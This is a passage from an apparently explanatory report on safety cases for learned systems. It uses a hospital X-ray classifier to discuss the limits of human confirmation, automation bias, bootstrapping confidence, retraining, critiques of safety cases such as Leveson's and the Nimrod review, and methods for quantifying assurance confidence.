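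Critics told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors have not yet published their reports. According to the announcement, they will assess particular claims, whereas a British nuclear inspector reviews the operator's safety case and can withhold permission.

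## What human confirmations prove, and for how long

In staged deployment, a long run of confirmed predictions counts as grounds for letting a narrower model, such as the X-ray classifier, act. But even 3,000 genuine confirmations can leave dangerous errors undiscovered, and a new software version can make those confirmations out of date.

### Errors that the reviewers miss too

Suppose the hospital has collected 3,000 predictions on urgent images and its reviewers disagreed with none of them. If the reviewers never make mistakes, the failure-free bound lets the hospital claim with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of urgent images. If they overlook 40% of the classifier's misses, only 60% of those misses cause a disagreement. Where $p$ is the classifier's true miss rate and $m$ is the share of its misses that reviewers overlook,

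$$\text{disagreement rate} = p\,(1-m)$$

The 3,000 cases put an upper bound of 0.1% on the disagreement rate, so the upper bound on $p$ is 0.1% divided by 0.6, or about 0.17%. To restore the original claim, the hospital would need about 5,000 cases without a disagreement.

An extra 2,000 cases is manageable. Finding $m$ is harder, because it can be much higher than the reviewers' ordinary miss rate. In the earlier example, subtle cases made up a tenth of the urgent images but two-thirds of the classifier's misses. Suppose a radiologist overlooks 1% of obvious urgent findings and 60% of subtle ones. That radiologist misses about 7% of urgent findings overall, but 40% of those that the classifier also misses. A hospital that used 7% for $m$ would think it had allowed for human error, but its limit of 0.11% would be too low.

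People miss subtle collapsed lungs. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with help from AI, so they must have had plenty of room to improve. Radiologists working without AI would probably have done better than the unaided specialists, but we can't assume they would catch everything.

The hospital could estimate $m$ by slipping archived images with known urgent findings into the normal reading list, ideally images that the classifier got wrong. If radiologists overlooked 20 out of 50, the estimate would be 40%, but the hospital could claim with 95% confidence only that $m$ is below about 53%. That moves the limit on the classifier's miss rate to 0.21%. Confidence in this limit is lower, though still at least 90%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong.

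### Findings that never appear

Even perfect reviewers cannot confirm a prediction about a case that never arrives. If a finding occurs once in 50,000 urgent images, the chance that it is absent from all 3,000 is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.94$$

The hospital would need about 150,000 urgent images to have a 95% chance of seeing the finding at least once. At 20 a day, collecting them would take more than 20 years, and one correct label would prove little.

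The claim about the average remains sound, because the classifier could miss such a rare finding every time and still miss fewer than 0.1% of urgent images. If the finding is deadly, the safety case therefore needs a separate claim about it, supported by archived images from many hospitals. With 59 independent examples and no misses, the hospital could claim a miss rate below 5% for that finding.

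Readers can easily mistake an absence of cases for a good result. Kwong and colleagues report that their final kidney model found more than 90% of the obstructed kidneys in every subgroup they checked, but their table has no score for one postal area, evidently because none of the kidneys from there was obstructed.

### Reviewers who have already seen the answer

Once the classifier's labels appear on the screen, $m$ also depends on how people respond to them. People may show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

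Dratsch and colleagues measured how suggestions believed to come from AI affect radiologists' ratings of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls their result the clearest experimental estimate of this effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

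The last column of the table gives the limit on the hospital classifier's miss rate if reviewers who caught errors this often had accepted 3,000 predictions without objection.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Limit on the miss rate after 3,000 acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.50% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.40% |
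| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.22% |

This conversion is rough because BI-RADS has several categories and the X-ray classifier has only two labels. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later images, far more often than would be acceptable in a classifier trusted with the queue. Reviewers who see an error once in 1,000 images might be less alert than these radiologists were, and the true limits would then be higher.

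Other experiments have found a smaller effect. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI system's decision and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. Having to commit to an answer first may have protected participants somewhat from the AI's errors.

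With those overall figures, the AI would improve average accuracy unless it was wrong almost three-quarters of the time. A hospital could therefore have good reason to show its staff the labels and still not count the staff's agreement as evidence that the labels are right.

What a confirmation proves also depends on what the reviewer is asked to confirm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, gave trainee radiologists some incorrect estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A wrong category with the right management occurred in only 4.3%. If the X-ray hospital recorded only what its radiologists saw in an image, it would miss such errors in how they managed the patient.

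Warning people that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its incorrect advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after being warned, and experts did too.

The hospital could measure automation bias in its own staff by adapting the design of *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). In that study, nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. The software gave at least one false alarm on half the scans. For its X-ray classifier, the hospital would instead choose images that the classifier had wrongly cleared. In daily use, the hospital could require radiologists to record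 their own judgement before they see the classifier's label.

### Patients who never come back

A radiologist's report is a substitute for knowing the patient's true condition, which may become clear later or never. If the radiologist and the classifier both label an image routine, the patient goes home. A patient sent home with a small collapsed lung may recover without treatment, go to another hospital, or die without anyone connecting the death to the X-ray.

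In the 150 days that the hospital needs to collect 3,000 urgent images, it also takes 27,000 routine ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 8% of those, the radiologist and the classifier agree that the other 25,000 or so are routine.

Suppose specialists re-read a random 1,000 of these and find nothing urgent. The hospital can say only with 95% confidence that no more than 73 urgent images were missed by both the radiologist and the classifier. It knows of 3,000 other urgent images, so 73 missed ones would mean a miss rate of 2.4%, far above the limit of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that no more than three were missed, the specialists would have to re-read over half of the 25,000 without finding an urgent one.

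Searching later medical records takes less work, but the patients with later records are not a random sample. People who feel worse are more likely to return, and those who have died or moved away don't return. The hospital could try to trace a small random group of patients, including those with no later records, and use the result to judge how misleading the records are.

Some confirmations are also slow. In the kidney trial the confirmation was surgery, which can come years after the first ultrasound. A child who will need an operation in two years counts as a false alarm until then, so the model's apparent accuracy depends partly on when the researchers stop collecting records. For the X-ray classifier, if confirmation took six months and the supplier released a new version every four months, the newest confirmed results would always be for a version the hospital had already replaced.

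### When the model's actions change its inputs

During a silent trial, the classifier has no effect on which images arrive. That stops being true once it controls the queue.

Suppose emergency doctors notice that images marked urgent now get read within minutes, and begin to order X-rays for patients they would previously have watched for an hour. The hospital goes from 200 X-rays a day to 300, still with 20 urgent ones. The first classifier caught 97% of urgent images and wrongly flagged 8% of routine ones. At 200 images a day, about 57% of flagged images are urgent. At 300, only about 46% are, so radiologists read more false alarms between urgent cases. The classifier is as accurate as before, and the silent trial measured its accuracy correctly. But the trial could not reveal this problem, because doctors had no reason to order more X-rays until the classifier's flags changed how soon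 images were read.

A machine-learning system's outputs can corrupt the evidence that people later use to judge it. If a surgeon operates because a model predicts a kidney obstruction, the operation counts as confirmation of the prediction. If a supplier retrains an X-ray classifier on reports by radiologists who saw its labels, the new training data will treat some of its old errors as correct answers.

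A similar problem affects the log of a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. When the monitor allows a move and nothing else intervenes, recordings of what happened next can show whether that was right. If the monitor intervenes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, including how other drivers would have reacted, so it is uncertain whether the intervention was right. In a synthetic extract from such a log by Salako and Muhammad, all three interventions need this reconstruction and none of the three allowed moves does. Every decision of a monitor that runs silently can be checked against events, because it never intervenes.

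### Bootstrapping

If some effects appear only when a model acts, somebody has to let it act before the evidence is complete. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this could be justified for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. Tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, too few to support a prediction for the whole life of an aircraft type. But a regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

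Engineers call this bootstrapping. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how large each extension can be. They calculate the probability that no mishap will happen during a stated amount of future operation. The assessor provides $P$, the initial probability that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have a fault, it has an unknown probability $q$ of causing a mishap on each use. After $T$ uses without a mishap, the probability of getting through another $F$ is

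$$R = \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T+F}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T}}$$

In this simplified form, the assessor follows conservative Bayesian inference and uses the value of $q$ that makes $R$ lowest. If $P$ is 0.92, a period of safe operation of any length supports 95% confidence that no mishaps will occur over the next five periods of the same length.

The worst value of $q$ in this case gives a faulty system a 69% chance of surviving the first period, so survival lowers the probability that the system is faulty only from 8% to 5.7%. A faulty system would have an 84% chance of a mishap in the next five periods, so the overall risk is 5.7% × 84%, or about 4.8%.

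The result depends on several assumptions:

- mishaps are independent, and each use carries the same risk;
- the system and the way people use it stay the same;
- somebody notices and records every mishap;
- the assessor can justify $P$.

The last assumption does much of the work. The table shows the value of $P$ that an assessor needs for extensions of different lengths.

| Future operation, compared with past operation | $P$ needed for 95% confidence | $P$ needed for 99% confidence |
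|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The same amount | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Five times as much | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times as much | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A very long extension requires the assessor to be almost as confident before operation starts as after it. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this requirement, and it is a good reason to prefer short extensions.

The extension also has to be measured by amount of use, because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. In one example, five pilot vehicles run safely for 24 months, a total of 120 vehicle-months. An extension of five times the past operation then supports another 600 vehicle-months. If ten new vehicles join every month, the allowance lasts only about 10 months. If three a month join for the first year and ten a month after that, it lasts 15.4 months. In both cases, further safe operation extends the allowance.

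Bishop and colleagues think this version suits simple vehicles in protected places, such as heavy trucks in an open mine. They do not expect anyone to have much confidence that a self-driving car for public roads has no dangerous faults. For early road tests, they offer an approximation that treats a very low accident rate as zero. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car will cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in a test phase without accidents. Each stage can then have up to three times as much driving as all the previous stages combined. One car could drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 vehicle-months, the next stage could have 39, so the nine cars could drive for another 4.3 months.

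The approximation works only if the mishap rate multiplied by the number of future cases is well below the risk the assessor accepts, so it fails for the X-ray classifier's ordinary mistakes. At 1 miss in 1,000 and 600 urgent images a month, the hospital should expect 0.6 misses a month. The hospital could use bootstrapping for something much rarer, such as a death caused by the new reading order, if it had a reliable way to recognise one. It would probably also want more than 90% confidence, which would require a stronger initial belief.

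Bootstrapping also supports more of the same activity, not a new kind of authority. A silent trial cannot cause a mishap, so its perfect safety record is no evidence of what will happen when the classifier reorders the queue. Bishop and colleagues allow assessors to count potential accidents, and the hospital could count wrong labels that would have delayed a patient, but that count would not account for the doctors who order more X-rays. A better use of bootstrapping would be to let the classifier reorder the queue for one afternoon a week, then two, and check each time whether the mix of images has changed.

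### New sites and retrained models

Moving a system to another site breaks the assumption that its use stays the same. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), engineers tend either to reuse all their old evidence or to discard it. The paper calculates how much of it they can keep. In its example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in the new conditions, partly because dangerous situations make up 9% of driving in spring and summer, compared with 14% in autumn and winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 situations.

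The claim is that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations in the new season, summer. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises the figure to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor still can't be sure that summer is no worse than winter.

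An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is useful when new evidence is hard to get. But it comes from one set of invented beliefs, and it depends on having good reason to think the new place is no harder. The hospital's new clinic, where half the urgent cases are subtle, is harder than the main hospital, so by this reasoning the old confirmations would not count there.

Conditions can also change at a familiar site. In the kidney study, Philips machines produced 60% of the original scans but only 23% of those in the first silent trial, although both sets came mainly from the same hospital.

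Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work. Retraining is a harder problem because a better average can hide new errors. Retraining improved the TIGARS network classifier's average, but the classifier then got 784 sessions wrong that it had previously got right.

The hospital can keep part of its evidence if it has stored the 3,000 urgent images and their confirmed diagnoses. It can run the new version on them, and if that version makes no mistakes, the 0.1% bound applies to it too, for patients and equipment like those in the original trial. This works only if the supplier did not train the new version on those images, so the hospital should not give them to the supplier. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the hospital tested 20 unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that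 at least one passed would be 64%.

A replay would not reveal a new fault in how the installed software reads live images, such as the file-format problem in the kidney trial. To find such a fault, the hospital would need another silent run, which could be shorter than the first.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a silent run adds anything to ordinary tests of an upgrade. The study used a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects, with 18 good upgrades and 24 deliberately faulty ones. Each upgrade had to pass compatibility checks and isolated tests before running silently alongside the current version, in what is called shadow mode. Upgrades that passed were put into use under monitoring and could be rolled back.

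Isolated tests found 60% of the regressions that these two stages detected, and shadow running found the other 40%. Only shadow running detected an upgrade that kept retrying a task under realistic timing. Qin and colleagues estimate that without the shadow stage, 6.2% of activated upgrades would have led to unsafe behaviour, compared with none in the full process. They calculated this mostly from existing records, though a partial rerun gave similar results.

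The 40% figure should not be applied to a hospital. It depends on which faults the researchers planted. The whole experiment was simulated, including the supposedly live inputs. Software compared the new version with the old one, so the experiment did not test whether human reviewers would overlook errors or defer to the machine. Because the new version did not control the arm, shadow running also could not show how its movements would change its later inputs.

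The benefits of upgrading were modest too. In the final round, the arm completed 65.5% of tasks with no upgrades, 67.4% with the full process and 72.9% when every upgrade went straight into use. The full process kept about a quarter of the average gain, though the results varied so much that this fraction is uncertain. In a comparison of three operating settings, the full process stopped every faulty upgrade but had a "false accept rate" of at least 54%. Both results can be correct only if the rate actually counts good upgrades that were rejected, which would mean the process rejected more than half of them.

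### Safety cases that change with the system

Repeating the whole safety case for every update would be slow, and several proposals are meant to avoid this. A dynamic safety case links its claims to data from operation, so people can see when a claim no longer holds and revise it. Bishop and colleagues note that ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, already calls for updating the safety case with feedback from operation. For the X-ray classifier, a rise in the share of subtle cases could prompt a review of the claim about missed urgent images before anyone is harmed.

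*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes automating much of this work. Each safety claim becomes a software-readable record of the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions, and a link to the exact file tested. When a developer changes one part of the system, the software finds every claim that depends on that part and rechecks only those. It also blocks any release that violates the safety policy.

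The rules for combining claims need as much scrutiny as the claims. In Zhao's illustration, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates a new accuracy of 92%. That is the correct average across the documents, but if half of the users' questions concern the new ones, the relevant figure is 87.5%. The calculation leaves out the operational profile, the same flaw that makes a failure rate unreliable when it is measured on the wrong mix of cases.

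Later in the illustration, an automated fact-checker detects a rise in the chatbot's error rate from 2% to 5%, probably because users have begun to ask about topics that the documents cover poorly. This exceeds a limit of 4%, so the software reinstalls the previous version. The older version is unlikely to answer questions on the new topics any better, though reinstalling it would help if an update had caused the errors. The fact-checker can also miss errors, just as a radiologist can. If it missed 40% of them, the true rate would be 8.3%.

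Zhao uses the chatbot as an illustration and does not measure whether the framework makes a system safer. The framework's records would still help the hospital see immediately which claims depended on an old version of the classifier. For questions that are hard to settle by measurement, Zhao would require a signed expert review before release, so people would still make some of the decisions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some updates to medical devices that use AI in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed tests.

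Agreeing the tests in advance makes it harder to choose a pass mark after seeing the results. A dynamic safety case gives this protection only if its limits are also set beforehand, but it can respond to changes that nobody planned, such as a new mix of patients, whereas an FDA plan covers only foreseen changes to the device. The manufacturer may run the agreed tests on images from other hospitals, so this hospital would still need to run each new version silently on its own patients before letting it change anyone's place in the queue.

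## Whether writing a safety case improves safety decisions

The hospital would spend months writing a safety case for its X-ray classifier, and would have to revise it with every software update. Its staff could use that time for other safety work, such as re-reading old images. Supporters believe that writing a safety case improves people's decisions, while some critics think it can worsen them.

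### Setting out to prove safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is that people who have to make such an argument will look for evidence that the system is safe and may overlook evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias comes first in the list of her criticisms in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

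The wording of the task could greatly affect what the hospital's staff notice. If managers asked them to show that the classifier was safe, they would probably start with the archive test, in which it caught 97% of urgent images. They would be more likely to notice that none of those images came from the new X-ray machine if managers asked how the classifier could kill somebody.

The bias might also affect reviewers. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that safety cases draw regulators into the applicant's way of thinking when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment to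 both civil aviation and safety-case assessors, and reported seeing no systematic bias.

These replies are evidence against the claim that safety cases cause confirmation bias, but they are poor evidence that the bias is small, because people rarely notice it in themselves. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias.

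Prescriptive rules can hide the same problem. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that a committee writing a standard in effect constructs a safety case for a whole class of systems, but generally doesn't write the argument down. An outsider would therefore struggle to find out if the committee had considered only favourable evidence.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, the former offshore regulator Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger. He says this danger is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging each safety case, and he thinks Leveson pays too little attention to their role. His defence means that the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reads it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems* (2018) lists this dependence on regulatory culture among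 the main published criticisms.

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data does not support her claim. But the data he cited begins in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so it cannot show whether the regime reduced accidents.

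They also disagree about a comparison with American nuclear submarines. Wilkinson argues that prescriptive rules can work for submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar designs, whereas many companies run offshore platforms that differ widely. Learned components are more like the platforms in this respect.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had just refuelled in mid-air, and The Independent reported that a military inquiry found leaking fuel had touched a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had already written a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers".

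The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to extracts in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this have little reason to search hard for hazards.

Thirty years is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if a fleet had flown for 30 years without a fatal fire, the failure-free bound would support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that such fires happen less than once every ten years. Staged deployment can lead to a similar mistake, because a team that has watched a classifier make 3,000 correct predictions may treat the safety case for the next stage as a formality.

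Independent review also failed. One of the people responsible for it signed off BAE Systems reports, or approved the sign-off, without reading them, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*.

Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too much on this one seriously flawed example. He is right that it cannot show what safety cases usually achieve, but it does show that a safety case and an appointed independent adviser are not enough to ensure safety. The safety case may even have done harm. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the inquiry named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety".

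However, Haddon-Cave also called the safety review the "best chance to prevent the accident". A competent search for ways fuel could meet a heat source might have saved the aircraft. He wanted safety cases to be about managing risk rather than assuming safety, so he was criticizing how people write them more than the idea itself.

### What researchers have measured

Habli and colleagues at York, who work on safety cases and support their use, call the empirical evidence for the method's value weak and warn of a "crisis of legitimacy".

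The main study of whether assurance cases work is a 2017 report for NASA by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. They identified seven claims made by supporters, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification. As Habli and colleagues note, the results come entirely from interviews and earlier literature, which contains very little systematic research. These results can show that practitioners often like assurance cases, but not that they make better decisions with them.

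A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, has the same limitation. It found good support for the view that Britain's offshore regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, writing the safety case was the first time they had examined their operations so rigorously. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

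In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, based partly on real examples. Reviewers can use it as a checklist, and it is evidence that written safety arguments contain errors that experts can recognise. But a list of fallacies does not show how often they lead to a wrong decision, or whether engineers reason any better when they don't write an argument.

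Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of safety decisions made with and without a safety case. Comparing accident rates would be difficult because major accidents are rare. Suppose safety cases halved the accident rate, and researchers compared two equally large groups of similar plants, only one of which used them. They would need to observe about 70 major accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies also keep many safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice.

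Habli and colleagues therefore suggest studying the steps by which a safety case is supposed to help. They outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that the usual aviation guidelines require. Researchers would first use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how well engineers understood the hazards, then spend five years counting safety events caused by the software.

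One hypothesis is that a clearer, more rigorous argument would make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software. Another is that it would reduce safety events for an autonomous taxiing system. Both fit the McDermid Square, a model in British defence guidance in which a more novel problem or solution needs more argument, evidence and independent review. If the hypotheses are right, a safety case should help most with learned components, but nobody has tested this.

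### Attaching a number to confidence

Some researchers want to replace an assessor's overall impression with a calculation, in which the assessor rates each piece of evidence and a formula combines the ratings into a level of confidence in the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study, examined twelve such methods. Five use Bayesian networks, in which the probability at each node depends on the nodes that feed into it. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related ideas, which distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence, and one takes a weighted average.

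Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

One of their arguments covers 21 hazards. Formal verification is supposed to show that engineers have eliminated 20 of them, and other evidence supports the claim that the remaining one is very unlikely.

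| Version of the argument | Support for the safety claim | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| Very poor evidence for one hazard | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The same poor evidence, with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

The method accepts the second version because support is much higher than uncertainty, so the good evidence for other hazards hides a serious problem. It rejects the third version, even though the system and evidence are the same. An analyst could therefore change the decision by describing the hazards differently.

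The X-ray safety case has the same problem if the hospital averages its confidence across hazards. Suppose it is 90% confident that it has controlled each of three hazards and 10% confident about the fourth, the alarm. The average is 70%. If staff then split the mislabelling hazard into ten findings, each at 90%, the average rises to 84% even though the alarm is no more reliable.

Doubts about the list of hazards barely affect the result of another method. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. A third method uses a questionnaire to judge whether a hazard log is trustworthy. Two incompetent engineers could score very highly on it if they worked independently and had records of their training.

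Graydon and Holloway reused the original examples' weights and rules wherever possible, and poor evidence about one hazard is not unusual. Assessors need help in exactly that situation, so it would be a weak reply to say that these cases are unusual and that the methods are accurate on average.

The papers offered little evidence that their methods were accurate. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged parts of arguments, and their answers typically differed from the method's by about one category on a five-point scale. The method's designers used the same data to adjust it and to test it. Researchers presented another method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral, but none had results to judge by.

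For methods that score a whole argument, Graydon and Holloway propose checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Researchers could run the first two tests without waiting for an accident. Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying probability theories are wrong, and their counterexamples do not apply to conservative Bayesian inference, which puts a limit on one measurable failure rate and does not score a whole argument.

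### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) assess confidence differently in a method they call Assurance 2.0. They first ask whether the argument is logically sound, then record what could undermine it, and only then use probabilities.

The method restricts authors to five forms of argument. In the X-ray safety case, they might look like this:

| Form | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
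| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes the hospital's three criteria |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | Each of the four hazards gets a sub-claim |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something equivalent | Accuracy on archived images stands in for accuracy on future patients |
| Calculation | Derives one value from others | Twelve misses in 400 images give an upper limit on the miss rate |
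| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | The test report supports the claim that the classifier caught 388 of 400 urgent images |

The author next has to justify each inference with a side claim. Ideally, if the sub-claims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must also be true. The hospital would have to claim that its four hazards are the only important ones to justify the decomposition, and that future images will resemble the archive to justify the substitution. It may be unable to prove either claim, but a reviewer can see exactly which assumptions to challenge.

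The third step is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons a claim, inference or piece of evidence could be wrong. The new X-ray machine is a defeater for the substitution. Hospital staff would record each defeater and its resolution in the case, so that reviewers could see what the authors considered and later authors would not have to repeat the work. Bloomfield and Rushby intend this search to guard against confirmation bias, so it directly addresses Leveson's objection.

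Some defeaters will remain, and the last step is to record them as residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults. Engineers may have good reason to think that two is enough, but a third is still possible. They have to consider how likely it is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether to accept the risk. For the hospital, a deadly finding that occurs once in 50,000 urgent images is a residual doubt, because the silent trial will probably never include one.

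Bloomfield and Rushby assign a probability only to a sound case, and they use it mainly to assess residual doubts or to decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. Requiring soundness first would prevent the error in the 21-hazard example, because a reviewer who found that the evidence for one hazard had failed would have to deal with that hazard before anyone calculated an overall score.

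Assurance 2.0 is a considerable improvement on a diagram with no stated reasons. But its logic cannot reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, and the people searching for defeaters may also be the ones who want to use the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that too much formality could make a case harder to discuss and obscure doubts that are difficult to express in logic. Assurance 2.0 needs the same kind of testing as the methods it is meant to improve on.

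### Reporting evidence without arguing for safety

Ryan Greenblatt, who wants AI developers to publish risk reports instead of safety cases, makes a similar criticism. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people worse at judging what is true, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

This objection is stronger when a developer intends to continue regardless of the evidence. A hospital that cannot make its safety case can leave the X-rays in order of arrival. An AI company racing its competitors may be unwilling to stop, so requiring it to argue that its model is safe gives its staff a reason to overstate their confidence. In a risk report, they could instead write that the risk is high.

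Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a failure that safety engineers themselves have long criticised. Tim Kelly, a founder of Goal Structuring Notation, complained in 2008 about safety cases that sit on a shelf. Feakins and colleagues respond similarly to Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that testing can stop once a developer has a single compelling safety case. British military guidance, however, requires people to keep managing risk until a system is retired.

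This fairly describes good practice, but it only partly answers Greenblatt, who is concerned with what developers will actually write. The Nimrod safety case shows that even an industry with established practice can produce a bad one. Risk reports have a weakness too, since a reader may be unable to tell which facts matter or what would change the developer's conclusion.

The two can be combined. A developer could first publish its evidence, including unfavourable results, and its best estimate of the risk, and then write a separate argument for why that risk is acceptable. A reviewer could reject the argument without having to extract the evidence from it.

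### Reviewing a case for a learned component

Confirmation bias affects safety cases for every kind of technology, but it is harder for a reviewer to correct when the system has learned its behaviour. A sceptical engineer could in principle have examined the Nimrod's fuel system and traced where a leak might go, but nobody can tell from reading the classifier's weights that it will miss a collapsed lung. Testing cannot fully make up for this because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it can cover only a fraction of the situations a learned component may encounter.

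A reviewer who suspects a problem therefore usually needs an experiment to confirm it. At the hospital, the reviewer might collect several hundred X-rays of small collapsed lungs and run the classifier on them. A reviewer with only the written case can point out that this test is missing but cannot learn its result. Independent reviewers of a learned component should have access to the model and suitable data, and enough time to use them.

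Developers often choose the test cases, the score and the pass mark, then write the argument that the result is good enough, so one blind spot can affect all of these. If they never thought of a certain kind of patient, they will not collect images of such patients, and the safety case will not mention them. Asking the same team to look for defeaters may not help much, because they are likely to overlook the same patients again.

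Although the SMIRK team used outside testers, it did not check the results for the construction worker separately. Outsiders can see the problem because the team published detailed results. A signed statement that an independent company had completed the tests would not have revealed it.

The hospital could take a similar precaution with modest effort. Before seeing any results, it could set the pass mark and ask a radiologist who had no part in choosing the classifier to collect a few hundred difficult images, keep them from the supplier, and write the argument against using the classifier.

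## Why standards bodies and regulators have not settled on one method

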